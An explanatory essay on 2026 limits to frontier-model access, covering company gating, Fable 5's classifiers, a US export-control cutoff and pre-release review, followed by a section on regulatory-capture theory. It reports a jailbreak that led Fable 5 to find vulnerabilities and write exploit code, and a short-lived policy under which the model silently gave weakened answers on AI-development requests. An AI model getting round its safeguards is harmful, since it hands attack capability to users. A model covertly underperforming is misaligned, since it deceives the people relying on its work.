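# Regulatory capture, restrictions on access to frontier AI models, and the case for sovereign and open-source alternatives

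## What is restricted, and what regulatory capture means

An access restriction on an AI model is any limit that a company or a government sets on who may use the model or for what. In 2026 such restrictions reached frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Critics argue that the restrictions shield incumbents, the established firms that lead the market, from competition. The incumbents here are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Defenders answer that the restrictions keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers and rival states. People on either side can accept a further argument, that countries other than the United States should stop relying on models that somebody else can withdraw.

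A good deal of this turns on a plain technical matter, namely whose computers the model runs on.

### How people reach a model

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. Training and running a model both take compute, which is processing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and puts the cost at $2.75 million. That model is small compared with leading ones, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says cost hundreds of millions of dollars each to develop. Few organisations can pay that, so nearly everyone who uses a frontier model uses one that somebody else trained.

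Most of them use a closed model, whose weights stay on computers the owner controls. Users reach it only through the owner's service, either by typing into a chat window or by having a program send requests through an API (application programming interface). The owner's system checks which account the request came from, runs the model and returns the answer. The customer cannot see how the answer is produced. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the process may involve several models, with other processing before and after them. The owner can refuse requests from one account, from every account in a country, or from everybody. Whatever the customer has built on the model then stops working at the next request.

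An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its training data and code may be secret. It runs on the user's own machine or a rented one without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot block its use. Websites that host the files can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it and share it. The developer also cannot make anyone install a fix for a dangerous flaw, and users can remove the model's safeguards far more easily than they could remove a closed model's.

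### Open-weight and open-source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a stricter test for AI. Everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms meaningful, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, provided they describe it completely.

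Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight but not open-source. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026. They contain 2.8 trillion parameters and take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* release lets anyone copy, modify and even sell the model, with some conditions. The important one is that a firm that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the firm and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Because some firms need permission to use the model, the licence alone is enough for K3 to fail the Initiative's test. Willison notes that Moonshot's own materials consistently use the term "open weight".

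Apertus 1.5 is an open-source model from Swiss public institutions, chiefly the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. It comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The team published the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence with no revenue threshold. Anyone downloading the models must first accept an acceptable-use policy, which a purist might object to. The larger drawback is capability. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models trail open-weight ones. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3, by contrast, scored close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks when it was announced.

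Someone worried about losing access needs the weights most, because they are enough to keep a model running. The data and code matter later, when the model is outdated and its users want a successor. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without the data and code.

At 1.56 terabytes, K3 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so most people who use it will reach it through a hosting company's API. That company can still cut them off, just as the owner of a closed model can, but they can then switch to another host. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

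As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public are closed models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and are some months behind. Meta and OpenAI have also released open-weight models, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want.

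### Three kinds of restriction

People arguing about "restricting AI" tend to conflate three practices that exclude different people: a company deciding whom it will serve and on what terms, a government ordering a company to stop serving some users, and a government barring its own residents or agencies from foreign models.

A company may choose its customers, and Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it says can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* reports that Anthropic let only a few operators of critical infrastructure use the model, and set aside $100 million to support their repairs. No regulator had the power to require this or to forbid a general release. The restriction shuts out everyone Anthropic did not pick, including would-be attackers but also independent researchers and small software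 makers with flaws of their own to fix. The chosen firms gain a head start, and the people who depend on them gain some protection. Anthropic gives up sales for a while but keeps the power to decide who gets access next.

A company that chooses its customers can also set terms for them, and it again decides alone. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes this as a defence against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The measure is aimed at competitors, but it also affects honest customers who had a use for editing the history.

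A government may instead order a company to stop serving some users. The US government has used export controls, which legally require a company to get a government licence before giving specified goods, software or technology to foreigners. Such an order can shut out many more people than it names. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic concerned foreign nationals, but the company disabled the two models in question for all its customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm advised other developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. This suggests that the difficulty is identifying foreign users, since a company that does not know who is foreign has few ways to exclude only foreigners. The company under the order loses business, and its rivals stand to gain,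 whether they are other American incumbents whose models the order does not cover or foreign suppliers beyond its reach.

Finally, a government may bar its own residents or agencies from using foreign models. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, reported such a ban in October, covering federal civilian agencies. Unlike a cutoff order, a foreign-model ban does not take access away from anyone abroad. The foreign supplier loses a market, users at home lose an option, and domestic suppliers gain customers.

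The DeepSeek ban is formally narrow, and Zhou found no general American ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October. The DeepSeek ban may still have a wider influence, since experts in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected it to affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose. If restrictions did spread to private business, they would hurt companies that use these models because they are cheap. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, and its reasons include lower costs across many industries, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). A government can forbid people to run weights they have already downloaded, but it cannot make the weights stop working, so a ban will mainly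 bind those with something to lose from disobeying, such as agencies and their contractors.

### Regulatory capture and the three claims

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry deliberately and consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. A rule that only incidentally benefits an industry is not captured.

This definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a list of winners, like the one just given for each restriction, cannot establish capture. They say that anyone alleging capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also give evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to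 have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard may miss some real cases, but they think it is much more common to see capture where there is none.

With that in hand, the dispute over frontier models separates into three claims.

The *incumbent claim* is that access restrictions serve incumbents. People use it to mean either that incumbents end up better off or that they brought about the restrictions in order to benefit. Only the second meaning is an allegation of regulatory capture. A company that rations its own product through customer selection may be acting selfishly, but this is not regulatory capture because it involves no regulation.

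The *security claim* is that the restrictions serve national security. It includes two arguments, and a person can accept one without the other. Customer selection and cutoff orders are supposed to keep a powerful American model out of the wrong hands. A foreign-model ban is supposed to keep a suspect model out of American systems. The House Homeland Security Committee worries that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. China's government rejects the case for the DeepSeek ban outright and calls national security a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

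These two claims are compatible, though participants usually treat them as rivals. A ban might keep out a real danger and also bring domestic firms more customers, and Carpenter and Moss expressly allow that an industry's gain may be a by-product of regulation that serves the public. Both claims might also be false of a particular restriction, if it was simply a mistake.

The *alternatives claim* is that other countries should build or adopt alternatives to closed American models. It is a claim about what to do, and it does not depend on why Washington acts. Suppose that a hospital in Canada runs its scheduling on a closed American model and an order cuts it off. The scheduling stops if officials were sincerely afraid of a cyberattack. It also stops if a competitor's lobbyists drafted the order. What the hospital needs to know is how likely a cutoff is, how much harm an alternative would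 prevent, and what the alternative costs. If *p* is the chance of a cutoff over some period, *S* the loss that having an alternative would save when one comes, and *C* the extra cost of keeping the alternative ready, including any work it does less well, then the alternative is worth having when

*p* × *S* > *C*.

Motive is not a term in this inequality, but it does affect the size of *p*. If security drives the orders, a close ally might hope for an exemption. If incumbents drive them, foreign customers have some protection, because incumbents want to keep selling to them. Under either motive, *p* is probably still above zero, particularly now that a cutoff has happened.

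Politicians who argue for alternatives have tended to cite the risks of dependence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said that having only one option is never a good idea. It also quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, who wants Europe to avoid risky dependence on any single dominant supplier, company or country. Neither remark accuses Washington of bad faith, and the case for alternatives doesn't depend on that accusation.

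The claim can still be false because *C* may be too high, which again has nothing to do with motive. The most ambitious alternative is sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can keep using, on terms it sets, without permission from another state or a foreign firm. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. He was more hopeful about adopting an existing model, which is cheaper, and thought Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some applications.

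## How access to the strongest models was restricted in 2026

There are few precedents for estimating the chance of another cutoff. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its strongest model only to organisations it had picked. On 9 June it released a successor to the public with some abilities blocked, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop serving foreigners. By the end of June, the White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next release. These restrictions rest on different kinds of authority, and users have different options under each.

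### Choosing the users: Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. This is staged access, in which selected users, usually defenders, get a model first and others get it later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners as the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The launch partners included Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, but not OpenAI.

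Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The $100 million that Anthropic committed was in usage credits, so much of the partners' early work was free. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

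The announcement contained no selection criteria beyond the general idea that members should be responsible for critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but a company that Anthropic had left out could not show that it qualified, because there was no published standard.

The group with access later grew to more than 200 partners, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. The White House reportedly resisted further expansion, partly because of the cybersecurity risk and partly because extra demand might leave less capacity for the government's own use. The evidence for this is weak, because Claw Times attributes it to the Wall Street Journal by way of The Verge. Claw Times also describes only opposition and does not mention an order. There is better evidence that officials had some say by June, when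 Anthropic wrote that it would expand access to the next Mythos model "in consultation with the US government".

OpenAI set up a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Users apply for access, and OpenAI checks their cybersecurity credentials and what they intend to do with the model, according to Machine Herald (2026), which draws on reports in TechCrunch and The Decoder. From 1 June, individuals with the highest level of access also had to use a phishing-resistant login method, presumably to keep attackers from stealing vetted users' accounts.

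Anthropic later moved in the same direction, launching an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access on 6 October. It placed Glasswing members in the Specialized Access tier. Other security teams can now apply for the tier that suits their work, which is an improvement on waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

### Blocking some uses of a public model

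On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and flag certain kinds of request. Fable 5 does not answer flagged requests. In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, explains that when a program sends a flagged request through the API, the API by default blocks it and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer.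 A business that had built a product on Fable 5 therefore had to plan for refusals, or some of its customers' requests would fail.

The classifiers that Anthropic described in its launch announcement differ a good deal in breadth. The cybersecurity classifier covers offensive work in general, including reconnaissance, movement through a network and the exploitation of flaws. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, but it now sent most requests in either subject to Opus 4.8 for the time being. The distillation classifier targets a pattern of use, large-scale attempts at distillation, rather than a subject.

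All of the classifiers block some harmless requests, and Anthropic intended this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the excess a safety margin: a request has to look clearly harmless to get through, so a user who gets slightly past the classifier has probably still not reached anything dangerous. At launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions with any fallback to the older model below 5%. The rate would vary widely by user, since a biochemist would get the older model on most professional questions and a novelist would rarely get it.

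As a further condition of using the new models, Anthropic stores all traffic to them for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through another company's cloud. It promises to use the data only for safety purposes. Customers whose own rules forbid such storage cannot use the models on these terms.

Fable 5 also had a limit on helping with AI research, which at first worked quite differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM (large language model) development". Its examples were the systems that prepare and run a model's first and longest stage of training, the infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them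 to Opus 4.8, but it would answer less well than it could, and the user would not be notified. To weaken the answers, Anthropic would modify the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or retrain a small part of the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, nearly all of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The limit on frontier development is separate from the one on distillation, although both concern the building of rival models and are easily confused. The first covers requests for advice, such as how to organise a training run. People distilling Fable 5 might ask it about anything, because they want its answers as training material. Anthropic told users about distillation blocks from the first day. It hid only the limit on frontier development, and only at the point of use, although the policy's existence was disclosed deep in a 319-page public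 document.

Researchers objected at once. A silently weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake, so the recipient had no reason to ask elsewhere. Anthropic backed down within about two days and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) contains its fuller explanation. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly.

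Anthropic kept the research limit itself. Under the system card as revised on 11 June, the apps visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason for the refusal. Anthropic still described the target as narrow and expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected, but warned that users might see more false positives. Willison was glad about the notices but would rather Anthropic had dropped the category entirely.

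### The export control order of 12 June

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can tell a single company that an item now needs a licence without first making a public rule. Trade lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. The directive that Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June was of this kind, since it concerned one company's two models and took effect immediately. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies the Bureau as the sender. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

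The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls can apply to people inside the country because giving technology to a foreigner in Chicago can count as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

A company can usually guess from an internet connection which country a user is in, but the rule concerns citizenship. Many requests also come from a customer's software rather than a person logging in, and one account may serve thousands of that customer's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and no grace period to build one, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the recall of a product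 deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own flagship models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. The figure does not support so broad a claim, because many people born abroad have become American citizens and this order applied to only one laboratory.

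#### The Amazon report and the retests

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the episode, describes this as obtaining information about how to conduct a cyberattack, while Anthropic describes the same material as routine defensive work.

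To test what an attacker could have done without Fable 5, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. It also reports that all eight models it lists for the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same result as Fable 5. If Anthropic is right, anything the order stopped an attacker from getting with the Amazon technique was available from other models.

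These results come from Anthropic and favour it, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. A more serious limitation is that the retests cover only what the Amazon researchers extracted, so they don't show whether a more persistent person could have used the same technique to reach abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to Mythos-class models, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing before the launch.

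Anthropic's account also changed a little. On the day of the order, it described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code, which it mentioned only in its post of 30 June. The change may have an innocent explanation, since on 12 June the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence and the company had had little time to study the report. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop almost all new releases.

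Anthropic has published a technical argument, but the government has published no analysis of its own. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The closest thing to an official explanation is a later letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* adds that Lutnick mentioned the company's commitment to work with officials on protocols and standards for assessing model security. None of this explains why officials thought the Amazon finding was dangerous or makes clear whether they accepted the retests.

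#### How the order ended

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off. Officials could approve a list of known organisations for Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to anybody. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after switching it off.

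Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raised false alarms, particularly during ordinary coding and debugging, and some users complained after the relaunch that the model had become worse. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Another part of the department had intervened because the earlier safeguards failed, but according to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

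Anthropic made four commitments to the government in the post announcing that the restrictions had been lifted. It would give designated officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It would set up joint research teams and provide computing capacity for government testing. It would also work towards a voluntary, industry-wide security standard.

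Anthropic presented these promises partly as a continuation of testing work that went back nearly two years, and did not describe them as a condition for getting the models back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* makes the narrower claim that the new guardrails were part of an agreement with the government. Lutnick's letter shows that officials at least took Anthropic's promises into account.

In June there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the government might still have rejected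 the scoring, but the two sides would have known what they disagreed about.

### Review before release: the June executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary procedure for checking powerful models before release.

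The procedure starts when a developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, and later to everybody else.

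The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners. The order sets no length for the stage that follows, so the public may wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft would have allowed the government 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

The procedure is voluntary on paper, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help smaller defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few such organisations would have been obvious candidates for Glasswing.

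OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first release affected, even before the procedure existed. In late June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to limit the model to a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. Fable 5 was still switched off at the time, which may have made the request hard to refuse.

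The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The request delayed all three, although OpenAI rated Terra roughly level with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. During the preview, only selected organisations could use the models, through the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

Accounts differ on who chose those organisations. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relying on The Information, reported that the administration would approve customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI would have to share the names to get them approved. TechSpot also reported that the administration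 reasoned a staggered release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the technology.

Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request over its GPT-5.6 preview and calls its own case voluntary, as Fortune (2026) noted. Commentators who describe the preview as "government-mandated" or as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic are therefore not quite right. OpenAI still objected, writing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

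The preview lasted about two weeks. The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies reviewed the White House's formal framework for evaluating AI models on 4 August, but the White House declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies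 from sharing models with other governments.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. A security firm that wants early access to a covered model is therefore in much the same position as one that wanted to join Glasswing in April, but it must now satisfy the government as well as the developer.

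The review's effect on releases after GPT-5.6 is hard to judge because the framework remains secret. When a model arrives late or goes first to selected customers, outsiders cannot tell whether the government asked for that or the company chose it.

### What is in force in December 2026

The controls of 12 June have been lifted, and both models are available again. The Commerce Department still has the power it used to impose them, so it could send another letter, to Anthropic or someone else, with as little notice as before. Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary framework remain in effect. The companies' own restrictions also continue, in altered form. Anthropic's October programme offers vetted security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers", which implies that ordinary users still get the full set.

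| Instrument | Who decides, and on what authority | What the user experiences | How it ends | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company gating (Project Glasswing, GPT-5.5-Cyber) | The developer, as a seller choosing its customers; for Mythos 5, in consultation with the government | Vetted users get the model and others do not | The developer admits more users or releases the model generally | Anthropic runs a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to |
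| Limits inside a public model (Fable 5) | The developer, through its safeguards and terms of service | An older model answers, or the API refuses and returns a reason; at first, Fable 5 gave silently weakened answers on frontier AI development | The developer narrows or removes the classifier, or vets the user for an exemption | Classifiers continue, with reduced blocking for vetted security professionals |
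| Export control order (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | The Commerce Department, under export control law | Both models stop working for everyone, without warning | The department approves particular users or lifts the order | Lifted on 30 June, but the department can issue another |
| Pre-release review (GPT-5.6 informally, then the August framework) | The NSA director decides which models are covered; developers take part voluntarily under Executive Order 14409 | The public waits while the government and then trusted partners use the model | The government finishes its review and the developer releases the model | In effect, under a framework still unpublished in mid-October |

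## How regulation can come to favour established firms

Economists and political scientists developed the theory of regulatory capture by studying railways, airlines, trucking and banks, long before AI regulation was considered. They wanted to explain why businesses sometimes ask for regulation and then fight to keep it. They found several ways a rule can favour established firms, including some in which the firms never sought the advantage.

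### What an industry can get from the state

The best-known explanation comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Most people now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

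Stigler thought an industry could want four things from a government: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and legally enforced prices. Butter producers, for instance, would like the state to suppress margarine. He expected most industries to prefer entry control to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer.

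Politicians supply these favours, in his account, in return for votes and resources such as campaign contributions and party workers. The public has far more votes than any industry, but it often loses because finding out about a policy takes effort. If a rule costs 300 million people a dollar each and gives three firms $100 million each, nobody will spend an afternoon studying it to save a dollar, while each firm could spend millions defending it and still come out ahead. The firms also find it easier to organise, since three companies can see whether each is paying its share of the lobbying and 300 million people cannot. Elections don't solve the problem, because a voter chooses between candidates with positions on hundreds of issues and can't vote against oil quotas alone.

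Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. His best test concerned the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. If interest groups shaped the limits, states should have allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls. He also expected higher limits where the roads were good. All three patterns appeared for four-wheel trucks, and together they explained about half the variation in limits between states, compared with about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Officials who only wanted to protect the roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on good roads, so that result doesn't help to decide between the theories. Stigler ran a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbering and dentistry, and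 conceded that its results were "not robust".

In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

### Why the industry rarely gets everything

If politicians simply sold regulation to the highest bidder, regulated industries would charge monopoly prices. Sam Peltzman, also an economist at Chicago, explained in a 1976 article why they usually don't. Suppose an official sets the price *P* of some product. The industry's profit π depends on that price. The official's political support *M* rises with profit, because grateful firms contribute money, and falls with the price, because consumers resent paying more. The official does best at the price where

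(support gained per dollar of profit) × (extra profit from a small price rise) = (support lost among consumers from that rise).

Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a small cut from that price costs firms almost nothing and pleases consumers. An official who needs any consumer votes will therefore keep the price below the monopoly level. A small increase from the competitive price may bring firms a noticeable profit while costing each consumer too little to change many votes. The official normally settles on a price between the two, so capture is partial.

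This is more realistic than Stigler's version but harder to refute, because almost any price between the two extremes fits it. Its predictions about how the price will change are easier to test. For example, the regulated price should fall if consumers become better organised.

Carpenter and Moss make a related distinction between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common, and the case studies in their book, which range from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, found that industry influence was limited. So showing that an agency is captured does not show that it should stop regulating.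 *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), from ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, also concedes that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

### Sincere allies

Bruce Yandle, an academic economist, joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, some of the companies affected by costly rules feared he would get those rules removed.

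Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example in the title. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and their objection gives the laws a public reason. Bootleggers support the same laws because they profit from selling more illegal liquor when the bars are shut.

So a law can be captured even if some of its supporters are sincere. Evidence that someone profited from it isn't enough to prove capture, since the Baptists may have had enough votes to pass it without the bootleggers. One way to tell is to look at details on which the two groups disagree. For instance, Baptists would want the police to raid illegal sellers, and bootleggers would not. A law that closed the bars but gave the police no money for raids would suggest that the bootleggers had influenced it.

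Yandle also argued that clumsy rules can arise without lobbying. Regulators try to limit what they spend on enforcement, their risk of making a mistake and the chance of trouble with legislators. A simple requirement that applies equally to everyone therefore suits them, even if it wastes a great deal of other people's money.

### Information and a shared outlook

An industry can also influence officials who want neither money nor a job from it. A regulator often has to learn how a business works from the people who run it, and may lack the staff to check what they say. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of "information capture", in which interest groups exploit the requirement that American agencies consider every submission they receive. They bury the agency in complicated material, which makes it hard for anyone without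 a large technical staff to take part.

Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does. ProMarket lists two of his mechanisms: regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, and of people whose status they respect. Captured regulators may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

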